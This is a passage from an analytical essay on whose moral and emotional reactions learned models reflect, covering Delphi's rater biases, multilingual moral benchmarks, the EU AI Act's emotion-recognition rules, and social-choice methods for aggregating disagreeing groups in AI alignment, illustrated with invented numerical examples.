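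| How the builder trains the model | Prediction | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Absolute error (ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 1) | −3.7 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Majority label from all raters | "Upsetting" | Right on average | Wrong on average |

Hiring more raters in the same proportions doesn't help. Suppose everyone in group A finds the care home upsetting and nobody in group B does. If three random raters label it, the majority gives A's answer about 90% of the time, and with five raters this rises to 94%. The labels become more consistent as the minority's answers disappear, and a model that always gives A's answer will also look more accurate.

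Something similar may happen in general-purpose language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models' answers to the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas broadly match people's overall preferences, but are almost deterministic where people's answers are more graded. A preference that 65% of people hold could therefore become the answer nearly every user gets.

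Suppose the builder releases the least-squares model, and 30% of its users belong to group A and 70% to group B. The users' true average response is −0.5, but the model still predicts −3.0. The average squared error due to group differences rises from 4.0 among the raters to 11.5 among the users. A filter that blocks anything below −2 would block the care home story for everyone, even though most users belong to group B, which is mildly pleased by it.

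If the builder knows who belongs to each group and who will use the model, she can correct the average by weighting each rating from group A by 0.375 and each rating from group B by 3.5. The prediction then becomes −0.5, which matches the users' average rating but is still 3.5 points off for group A and 1.5 points off for group B.

Deployment is also hard to control once other people can build on a model. Jiang and colleagues' demonstration of Delphi received over four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the website gained a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking anything. But other researchers have since used Delphi to guide agents in text-based games and to make chatbots safer. People talking to such a chatbot wouldn't see Delphi's disclaimer, and might not know that Delphi had influenced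 the conversation.

### How users change the data

*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* (2025) found that people's judgements of an AI that gives moral verdicts depend partly on whether the verdict matches their own beliefs and partly on their attitude to AI in general. People in group B might therefore dismiss the care-home prediction. Dismissing it protects them from advice they can see, but not from a filter that removes a story before they see it.

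If dissatisfied users leave, the builder loses feedback from the people the model served worst. Suppose half of group B stops using the model. Group A now makes up 46% of the remaining users, whose average reaction is −1.3. If the builder retrains the model on their ratings, its prediction will be more accurate than −3.0 but will still overestimate how upset the original users were.

Other users may come to feel as the model predicts. Suppose each group's average moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards the model's prediction of −3.0 every year. After five years, group B's average would have fallen from +1 to about −0.6, and the model's error for group B from 4 points to 2.4. An audit at that point would show that the model had become more accurate for group B, even though only the people had changed. To detect that change, the builder would need ratings from before the release, or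 from similar people who had never used the model.

Nobody knows whether moral feelings drift like this, or how fast. People can also change their minds because an answer included something they had overlooked, which would be good. Ratings alone can't show whether a person has learned something or got used to the model.

### What Delphi took from its raters

In a test on unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi matched the raters' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models have a limited moral sense unless someone teaches them explicitly. The comparison doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the test labels came from the same kinds of raters as Delphi's training data. A model that had perfectly learned the views of a different group, such as Indian grandmothers, might have scored lower than Delphi.

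Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, examined whose morality Delphi had learned. They rewrote three standard questionnaires as statements it could judge, wording each one several ways because its answers were sensitive to phrasing. Of Shweder's three moral codes, Delphi put autonomy ahead of divinity and community. It also put care and fairness ahead of authority, loyalty and purity. It agreed with every statement that everyone's welfare counts equally and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good.

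Fraser and colleagues compared this profile with earlier research and concluded that Delphi mirrored young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, the kinds of people who had supplied most of its labels. They inferred this from group averages because they had no questionnaire answers from the raters themselves. The datasets also didn't record the raters' politics, so they based "liberal" on other researchers' findings about workers on the same website.

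Delphi didn't always match that profile. Fraser and colleagues gave it the five offensive but harmless stories from Haidt, Koller and Dias's study, and it labeled all five wrong. Of the participants in the original study, the Philadelphia students most resemble Delphi's raters, and they rarely called such acts universally wrong. Delphi also labeled as wrong 11 of 16 acts that only broke a convention, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

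The design of the labels could explain both results. Jiang and colleagues combined morals and manners in the Norm Bank because they doubt that the two can be coherently distinguished, so an answer such as "rude" counts as negative, just as "wrong" does. Delphi's raters may have thought the salad odd without thinking it immoral, but the label couldn't record the difference. A builder can impose her own view of morality through the form of the question as well as through her choice of raters.

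An early version of Delphi reportedly answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", while version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal in all or most cases. Either answer would misrepresent the views of tens of millions of Americans, and a user who saw only one wouldn't know about the other.

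Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 8,094 statements about human rights, each naming one of 213 kinds of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Its answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements overall and 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When they changed the wording to say that people *should* have each right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. Some of the apparent prejudice therefore probably reflected how the world treats the poor rather than a judgment about what rights they should have, though a user asking about her rights might not notice the difference.

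The team then had people correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 queries from the public. Training on these corrections reduced the disagreements from 1.3% to 0.7%. So correcting a model's answers to real queries can also repair it, at least where the people correcting it agree on what counts as a mistake.

### Emotional tone is a separate question

Two models can both support wearing masks in a pandemic while one writes about love for the community and the other about lives lost. He, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied this difference in tone in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* They had 36 language models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, then compared the emotions in them with those in tweets by American liberals and conservatives.

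A classifier scored each tweet for eleven emotions, including anger, joy and disgust. The researchers measured how well a model matched a group with

alignment = 1 − Jensen–Shannon distance

With base-2 logarithms, the distance ranges from 0, when two distributions of emotions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. If a model's tweets were 80% angry and 20% joyful while a group's were half and half, the alignment would be about 0.73. He and colleagues also adjusted for how similar emotions are, so expressing joy instead of love counts as a smaller mismatch than expressing anger instead of love.

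Nearly all the models were further from both liberals and conservatives than the two groups were from each other. The models were closer to liberals on COVID-19 but had no consistent lean on abortion. When He and colleagues then told the models to write from a liberal or conservative viewpoint, 8 of the 12 models trained to follow instructions moved closer on COVID-19 to the group whose viewpoint they were given, but they still didn't match it well and still leaned liberal.

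The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because liberals and conservatives on Twitter share a medium and its habits, while a language model asked for a tweet may write something more polished and cheerful than either group would, whatever its politics. The study also measured the feelings a text expresses, which may differ from those it causes, as when an angry tweet makes readers laugh. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

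### The same model in six languages

More recent studies have concentrated on verdicts. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models included versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, but not the strongest commercial systems.

One of their tests used UniMoral, the collection in which speakers of each language chose between two actions. Farid and colleagues compared the models' choices with the majority choice among speakers of the same language. They scored the models with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

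| Language | Agreement with its own speakers (weighted F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models' answers in Hindi therefore seem to fit Hindi speakers much less well than their answers in English fit English speakers. This may be because the models did the task poorly in Hindi, rather than because of culture. Their Hindi result is very close to 0.33, which is about what a model would score by always picking the same action if the two actions were equally popular. UniMoral's majority choices are also unreliable, because each dilemma had only three raters in each language.

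Farid and colleagues also translated a Chinese set of moral questions into the other languages. Although Chinese raters had supplied the answers, the models did best in Russian, at 0.51, and slightly better in English than in Chinese. If the models had been switching to Chinese norms whenever someone wrote in Chinese, they should have had some advantage in that language.

The models' explanations varied less than their choices. Farid and colleagues had another language model classify the ethical theories in explanations by Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer overall. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was more common. An expert's ratings of 40 explanations in English and Hindi agreed fairly well with the automatic classifications, but nobody checked the classifications in the other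 four languages.

The researchers go a little too far in describing this shared pattern as oriented towards the West, since answers to the trolley problem suggest that people in many countries care about consequences. The results are better evidence that changing the language of a question doesn't reliably bring in local values. On UniMoral, for example, how much raters cared about preventing harm didn't significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages.

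### Can broad training make up for narrow raters?

Someone who favours one model might reply that the raters hardly matter. A language model learns from a large amount of text before any rater sees its answers, so it may already have learned that many Indians consider eating with the left hand unclean. The raters would then mostly teach it the form of its answers, and an instruction to answer for someone in India could bring out the local view.

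Delphi correctly predicted that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but wrongly predicted that eating with the left hand is normal in India. It reached 86.9% accuracy after training on 0.1% of the Norm Bank's training examples, fewer than 2,000. This could mean that it had learned most of what it needed from earlier training. But if so few judgements can make a model agree this closely with its raters, a small and narrow group might be enough to set its default answers.

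An instruction might improve the prediction for group B but still leave it less accurate than the prediction for group A. In the care-home example, the prediction for B would have to move from −3.0 to 0, three-quarters of the way to B's true average of +1, to be equally accurate.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a prompt names the country. They used statements such as "People in {country} believe {topic} is {judgment}", and compared the models' scores with the World Values Survey, which covered 19 moral issues in 55 countries, and a Pew survey covering eight issues in 39. The correlations were:

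| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-9 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Qwen-72 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |

(GPT-4o gave its ratings directly, while the researchers calculated the other models' scores from the probabilities of particular words, so its results aren't strictly comparable.)

The encouraging correlations for GPT-4o mix two kinds of knowledge. A model can do well by representing that people nearly everywhere think worse of stealing than of divorce, which is part of the shared scenario effect S. But the objection depends on the model knowing how countries differ on each issue, which is the group-by-scenario effect GS. If the issue alone explained 60% of the variation in the survey, a model that ignored the country's name could reach a correlation of 0.77. Running the same prompts without the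 names would have shown how much the names helped.

The survey data may also contain errors. Mohammadi and colleagues recorded refusals and "don't know" answers as 0 on a scale from 1 to 10. If those zeros went into the averages, countries where many people declined to answer would look stricter than they are. *EvalMORAAL* (2025), which tested 20 models, warns that global averages can hide local gaps of up to 21 points.

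More detailed instructions don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) told an earlier OpenAI model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 30-year-old Nigerian woman. They placed its answers on a scale from traditional to secular and checked whether the answers reproduced the differences between age and sex groups in the World Values Survey. The model's answers explained 80% of the variation between groups in the United States but only 1% in Nigeria. Its average error for Nigeria was still the second lowest of the eight countries, so its answers were roughly right for Nigerians overall but captured almost none of the differences between groups.

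Telling a model to answer for a group can produce a stereotype of that group. The model's answers were generally more traditional than those in the survey, so its mistakes weren't all in a liberal direction. The errors were largest for Japan and the Czech Republic, the most secular countries in the comparison. The model also portrayed older people as more traditional than younger people, whereas the survey data, as Benkler and colleagues coded them, showed a slight trend the other way.

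To examine the role of broad training more directly, Farid and colleagues searched the published training data of the model OLMo-2-32B for phrases from its moral reasoning. When the model answered in Spanish, about 85% of the matching web documents whose language they could check were also in Spanish, and the same-language share was even higher for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers came from exact matches, so it wasn't simply copying.

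OLMo-2 had seen text in the right languages, but training on it didn't reliably produce answers based on local values. Those documents may contain few local opinions about everyday dilemmas, and English pages still made up most of the ten most frequent matches for Arabic and Hindi. A matching phrase also doesn't prove that a document influenced the answer. OLMo-2 is mainly an English model, and one trained on much more Hindi might do better.

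None of these experiments isolates the effect of the raters. To do so, a researcher could take one pretrained model, train one copy on ratings from group A and another on ratings from group B, and have both predict group B's reactions. If both copies predicted about +1, the choice of raters would hardly matter. Until someone does this, the objection seems partly right. Broad training and good instructions can reduce the mismatch, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on them for a country nobody has checked. Instructions also require knowing who the user is, and the designer of a public filter often won't know.

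### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act addresses part of this problem. Its preamble cites cultural differences in how people express emotions as one reason to distrust systems that infer them. Besides the ban at work and in education described earlier, the Act classes emotion recognition in other settings as high-risk and requires organisations to tell people when they are exposed to it.

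These rules depend on the Act's narrow definition of an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about their bodies or behaviour, such as their faces or voices. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explains that the ban covers systems that infer emotion from the way a person types, but not from the content of a written text.

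| System | Position under the Act's emotion rules |
|---|---|
| A camera system that infers employees' anger in meetings | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons |
| The same system used on customers in a shop | High-risk, and the shop must inform customers |
| A model that reads a news story and predicts how upset readers will be | Outside the rules, because it uses no biometric data |

A learned affect model that takes only text would therefore usually fall outside the emotion rules, even if it predicted one named employee's reactions from her earlier ratings. Data protection law would still apply to those ratings. If a builder collected training data by using software to infer volunteers' feelings from their faces or brain signals, that software might count as emotion recognition, and the builder would have to be especially careful if the volunteers were her own employees.

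The concern about culture in the preamble applies to text models too, since group B can react differently to a story whether or not a camera records the reaction. Other parts of the Act may help in some cases. For example, an employer who ranked job applicants' essays with an affect model would be using it for recruitment, which the Act also treats as high-risk. Training data for high-risk systems must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, so a builder who trained on 80% group A and sold to employers whose applicants were 70% group B could have a legal problem. The emotion rules would not require representative training data if a newspaper used the same model to choose stories for the same people.

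## Whose reactions should count when groups disagree

Representative training data can make a model's predictions equally accurate for everyone who uses it. But when one decision affects people who react differently, someone still has to decide whose reactions should count, even if every prediction is right.

As an invented example, a hospital that serves three communities needs one rule for terminal diagnoses. Under option X, the doctor always tells the patient first. Under option Y, the doctor asks the patient who should hear the news, and under option Z, each doctor decides case by case. A perfect conditional model predicts how people will feel about each rule, from −10 (very upset) to +10 (very pleased):

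| Option | Group A (45%) | Group B (35%) | Group C (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: tell the patient first | +5 | 0 | −5 | 1.25 |
| Y: ask the patient who should hear | +3 | +4 | −2 | 2.35 |
| Z: leave it to each doctor | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |

Many people in group C think it's cruel to tell someone they are dying. The model can predict group C's distress, but it can't determine how much that distress should count against group A's approval.

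### Which option wins

Each of the three options wins under some reasonable rule:

| Rule | How the hospital decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Count first choices | X |
| Average | Find the highest average reaction | Y |
| Protect the worst-placed group | Look only at the group that likes each option least | Z |
| Shared minimum | Exclude any option that some group dislikes | Z |
| Local deference | Give each community its favourite | X for A, Y for B, Z for C |
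| Corrected reactions | Correct for ignorance and bias, then apply another rule | Depends on the corrections |

Plurality, the rule for electing members of Britain's House of Commons, counts only first choices. Here it selects X, even though X would lose a head-to-head vote against either Y or Z. Groups B and C both rank X last, so it would lose each vote by 55% to 45%.

Averaging counts every reaction. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on training language models, holds that widely accepted axioms justify averaging people's utilities, which are numbers for how much they value each outcome. The best-known argument of this kind is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It shows that if individuals and society all weigh risks consistently, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual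 utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it doesn't show that everyone's feelings should count equally.

The comparisons that developers use to train chat assistants don't record how much better one answer is than the other, and training on them amounts to the Borda count described earlier. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds that if the developer first reduces each disagreement to a majority label, the result is the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. Both rules choose Y for the hospital, but Borda puts X second and Copeland puts it last. Borda tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, and critics say this rewards blandness.

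To measure the loss from such methods, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proposes dividing the best possible average utility by the average that the trained system achieves. For a hospital that chose X by plurality, the result would be 2.35/1.25, or 1.88.

The case for protecting the worst-placed group draws heavily on the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil might insist that AI bring the greatest benefit to the least well off. But everyone in groups A and B, who make up 80% of people, would be considerably happier with Y than with Z. The rule would still require Z even if group C were one person in a thousand.

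Some training methods have a similar aim. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes Group Robust Preference Optimization, which gives more weight to whichever groups the model fits worst. This may not help the most unhappy group, since a model can accurately predict the reactions of a group that is very unhappy. The paper also offers its own guarantees for many overlapping groups at once, such as women, group C and women in group C, but someone has to list the groups in advance.

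The result of a shared minimum depends on where the hospital sets it. If no group's reaction may fall below 0, only Z qualifies. If the minimum is −3, Y also qualifies, and the hospital needs another rule to choose between Y and Z.

Local deference gives an average reaction of 3.85, higher than any single rule can achieve, but it works only if the communities can have separate hospitals or wards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes cases by how much a system's behaviour harms other people. When the harm is small, they don't need to agree about the behaviour. For example, an app that helps someone break bad news to her own family can follow her values. When the harm is serious, people may still agree on a fair arrangement, such as compensation for those harmed.

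A system that only gives advice can sometimes avoid favoring one group's answer over the others. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three ways to preserve disagreement: present a range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or give answers in the same proportions as the population. The third would suit a hospital poorly. If the hospital applied X to a random 45% of patients, Y to 35% and Z to 20%, the average reaction would be about 1.6, well below the 2.35 for using Y every time.

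### Whether one group's +5 equals another's

The average counts a point the same no matter who reports it. If Y is chosen over Z, each person in group A gains 2 points, each person in group B gains 3, and each person in group C loses 3. Weighted by group size, the gain is 1.95 and the loss is 0.6. But if one point on the scale stands for more than 3.25 times as much feeling in group C as in the other groups, the loss is larger and Z has the best average. If one point stands for more than about 2.2 times as much feeling in group A as in the others, X has the best average.

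In measurement invariance terms, these are differences in loadings. A difference in intercepts can't change which option has the highest average. Suppose people in group C are reluctant to admit to pleasure, so all their ratings are 4 points too low. Correcting them raises every option's average by 0.8, and Y still has the highest.

However, that correction would change the choice under the rule that protects the worst-placed group. Group C's reactions become −1 to X, +2 to Y and +5 to Z. The lowest reaction from any group is now −1 for X, +2 for Y and +1 for Z, so the hospital would choose Y under this rule. Averaging requires the hospital to compare gains and losses between groups, while protecting the worst-placed group requires it to know which group is worse off to begin with.

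One proposed solution is to ask people how much they would pay to avoid an outcome. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that five dollars is five times one dollar, whereas a rating of 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times worse than a rating of 5. But dollar amounts give more weight to people who have more money. A rich patient might pay $500 to avoid mild embarrassment, while a poor one might have only $20 to spend on avoiding something she dreads.

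The voting rules plurality, Borda and Copeland use only the order in which each person ranks the options, so they don't require comparing how strongly different people feel. But they have other problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine individual rankings into one consistent social ranking. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the usual lesson of his work, that a rule can avoid giving some people a veto or the whole decision only if its ranking of two options depends partly on people's views of other options.

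The Borda example given earlier, in which 60% of people preferred A to B to C and 40% preferred B to C to A, has this feature. B won, but A would have won if C had not been on the list. Halpern and colleagues warn that this is a particular problem for language models, which can produce many paraphrases of one answer. Adding several versions of C would increase B's lead over A, even though nobody had changed their mind about A or B.

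### Reactions corrected for ignorance and bias

People's reactions sometimes depend on mistaken beliefs. Suppose group B likes Y because its members believe patients will answer the doctor's question freely. They then learn that most patients just say what they think their families want, and their reaction falls from +4 to 0. The average for Y drops to 0.95, so X wins with 1.25.

The philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory is an extreme version of this idea. It holds that a moral statement is about how a certain kind of observer would react. As Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) describe it in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Critics objected that no human being fits this description and that the theory neglects the role of emotion in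 morality.

Giubilini and Savulescu propose software that approximates such an observer but starts from its user's own values. It would direct someone who cares about animals to a suitable restaurant, for example, without trying to persuade anyone else to care. This respects people's independence but doesn't help settle disputes between groups, because two people with different values can be fully informed and still disagree.

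Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a more practical plan called "artificial improved democracy". They take inspiration from the American judge Thurgood Marshall, who argued in 1976 that people would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Their test case is who should get a donated kidney. Researchers would first ask people which features of a patient should and shouldn't matter, then learn from their choices how much weight they give each feature. By giving some participants more information than others, or showing them simpler cases, researchers could estimate what people would choose if they weren't ignorant or confused.

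This plan is appealing because it corrects people by their own standards. Most of Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's survey participants agreed that race, gender and religion shouldn't affect who gets a kidney, so removing their influence wouldn't impose anyone else's view on those participants. But in a society where most people thought religion should matter, the same method would leave that bias in place unless the researchers excluded it on other grounds.

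This method is also awkward to apply to a learned affect model. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg count intense anger, disgust and fear among the common sources of moral error, and those are some of the reactions such a model would predict. As with the debunking argument, a builder would need some other basis for deciding which reactions to discount. She would then need a rule for combining the corrected reactions, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that there are several and that it isn't clear which is best.

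### Imposed values and local prejudice

Defenders of one shared model and defenders of local deference can each accuse the other of letting the powerful decide.

One objection to a shared model is that it may impose one society's morality on the rest. Gabriel, following Rawls, expects reasonable people to keep disagreeing about how to live, and doubts that evidence and argument would persuade them all even of a true moral theory. Building a single doctrine into AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination if the technology were powerful enough. Group A might impose its morality without noticing if its members supplied most of the hospital's ratings and thought of "tell the patient first" as plain honesty.

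Someone who wants a shared model can reply that it only has to include what people nearly everywhere accept. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. People with different philosophies can support the same rights, some because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights promote welfare. But the most widely accepted rights, such as protection from violence, wouldn't help the hospital choose between X and Y. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance, but Gabriel notes that they have much less support in practice.

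People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found convergence on five principles, including fairness and privacy. But interpretations of the principles differed greatly across the documents, few of which came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia.

Deferring to local reactions may endorse local prejudice. Suppose most people in a region feel disgust at marriages between two ethnic groups. A model conditioned on region would predict that disgust correctly, and a filter that deferred to it would remove the couples' wedding photographs.

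Deference can also leave a minority worse off than a single rule would. If one of the hospital's towns is 80% group A and 20% group C, and it decides for itself by averaging, X wins with 3.0 and group C gets an option its members react to with −5. A single rule based on the regional average would have given them Y, which they react to with −2. A patient from group C who wants to know the truth has a similar problem in a ward run by group C, because the group's average doesn't show that any member feels as she does.

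Moral relativism, the view that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of a particular society, doesn't give outsiders a reason not to interfere, although some people use it to defend deference. In 1972 the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that people who argue this way rely on a rule of tolerance that they apply to every society, which is inconsistent with relativism. Relativism also makes it hard to explain how someone who opposed slavery in a society that approved of it could have been right.

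A better defence of deference is that outsiders have prejudices too, and may know less about the people they want to protect. Deferring to a society also doesn't have to mean deferring to its majority or its government. Gabriel considers an approach that aligns AI with local principles only if those principles have the right kind of support. A builder could require support from women and minorities as well as from the population as a whole. That condition seems sensible, but it is itself a principle that some societies would reject, so the builder would again have to defend a shared minimum.

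In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), people from 19 countries wrote and rated criteria for a chatbot's answers. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Participants wanted a respectful tone that neither praised nor condemned the practice. Some criteria called for assessing its effects on gender equality, while another called for leaving out moral commentary unless the user asked for it. The researchers' shortened list kept both the neutral tone and a mention of gender equality. That may be a good compromise, but a husband in rural Senegal and his second wife might disagree about whether it is neutral.

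### From what people feel to what ought to be done

Even honest, well-informed answers from everyone in the three communities wouldn't settle what is ethical, according to the argument in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019). Concluding that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest would mean inferring what ought to be from what is. Unlike the debunking argument, this objection would apply even to reactions that evolution hadn't biased.

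A builder could try to link the facts to the moral conclusion by adding a premise. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considers one candidate, "machines ought to have our values." Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accept that such a premise makes the argument formally valid, but they think it is plainly false, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have approved of slavery.

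They apply this to the model of moral weights that Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (a different Kim) built from Moral Machine answers. They have no objection to it as a summary of what people prefer. But if people in some country valued the lives of a minority less, a car based on their preferences would give those lives less weight. The designers could leave ethnicity out of the scenarios, but that would be an ethical decision of their own. The model would then describe the culture inaccurately, and nobody would have checked its remaining preferences for other prejudices.

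Averaging the preferences also doesn't turn them into utilitarian ethics. Utilitarians want to maximise something they consider good in itself, such as happiness, while a preference can come from prejudice. In the hospital example, some of group C's −5 may reflect distress at how doctors treat strangers from other communities. A utilitarian might count that distress as suffering, but many people would say that group C shouldn't have a say in what doctors tell a patient from group A about her own illness.

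Kim, Donaldson and Hooker start from three principles: an action's reasons must still make sense if everyone acts on them, it must produce at least as much utility as the ethical alternatives, and it must respect other people's autonomy. They would use surveys to help determine whether an action satisfies these principles. For example, pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap may be safe where drivers expect it, but could cause a crash where they don't. A survey could show what drivers expect in the place where a self-driving car operates. Similarly, the hospital could use a survey to find out how many patients want to know their diagnosis, but not to decide whether a patient's wishes should outweigh her family's.

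People also disagree about the principles, which is the weakness of this approach. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker derive their three principles from the idea that a good reason for one person must be a good reason for anyone in the same position. Many philosophers would accept that idea without accepting all three, and someone in group C might think respect for autonomy matters less than sparing a dying man pain.

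Gabriel replies that the problem is political, because the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, not to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He argues that if people discuss and vote on the hospital's rule, the result can have a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument lacks, because the people who have to live with the rule have endorsed it.

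This reply starts from a moral premise, that people are free and equal and should have a fair say in decisions that bind them, so it doesn't break the rule against deriving "ought" from "is". This premise is much more plausible than the premise that machines should copy whatever people feel, but a fair vote can still have a terrible result. Gabriel accepts this, and wants any procedure to allow for the possibility that nearly everyone is making a serious moral mistake.

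A legitimate procedure may therefore be enough for choices between options that each have a decent case. It is a much weaker defence of a rule that lets doctors lie to patients of one religion. Calling something a procedure also doesn't make it legitimate. *Justice After Identity* (2026) observes that a system trained to win a pool of raters' approval is aligned with that rating procedure, not necessarily with justice. It also warns that language models can write polished compromises that avoid deciding whose interests must give way.

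### Asking the public

Several organisations have tried to collect values from large numbers of people for use in AI. They have mostly asked for opinions or preferences between a chatbot's answers, rather than emotional reactions to moral scenarios, but anyone building a learned affect model would face many of the same problems.

One early attempt, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), trained a language model on principles from members of the public. The model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and mathematics. According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), about 1,000 Americans contributed, while PRISM, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, drew on 1,500 English speakers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) re-examined PRISM and found that shared values could hide disagreement. For example,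 people wanted truthful answers but had different ideas of what makes something true.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They ranked four possible answers to questions on sensitive subjects, and a language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with those rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker evidence of support for the rules than it looks, because participants didn't review the rules themselves, and the model that applied them had already learned from human preferences. Participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

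In CoVal, which uses the same participants, a small detail of the scoring can make a large difference. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to +10. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who had rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average that only its author rated. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each question, and the researchers say it often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants.

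In a follow-up test with 982 people, the scores correctly predicted an individual's preference between two answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A developer who reported only the second figure would make the criteria look better at representing people than they are.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these studies to use representative samples for chatbot answers. In it, 15,000 people in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States chose between answers that expressed different values, such as traditional and secular ones. Their preferences varied a great deal within every country. The English answers of 21 language models were nearly all secular and focused on self-expression, and matched only 41% of participants' preferences, so a vote among those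 answers would leave out what many people prefer.

Developers usually have language models write the answers that people choose between. If someone writes that she is struggling with a loss, one reader may want the reply to mention her faith and another may want it to be secular. If all four candidate replies are secular, voting can't reveal the first reader's preference. On average, only 15% of ordinary sets of four included a traditional answer. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write all four together and make them represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons and released them for other developers to use.

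*PLURAL* (2026), the newest collection, reaches far more countries by using existing survey answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories to generate synthetic training data. The surveys use nationally representative samples, so their coverage is much better than a website could achieve. But these people answered general questions about their values. Knowing that someone considers family important doesn't settle whether a doctor should tell a dying woman or her son first, so something other than the respondents has to decide cases like that.

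Reaching people directly is still hard. OpenAI funded several experiments in public consultation and reported that most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to technology. Some teams also found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI.

Even people who take part may have little influence. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* objects that participants in projects like these provide input but have no power over the final model. In OpenAI's survey, the company decided which proposed changes to adopt and didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.
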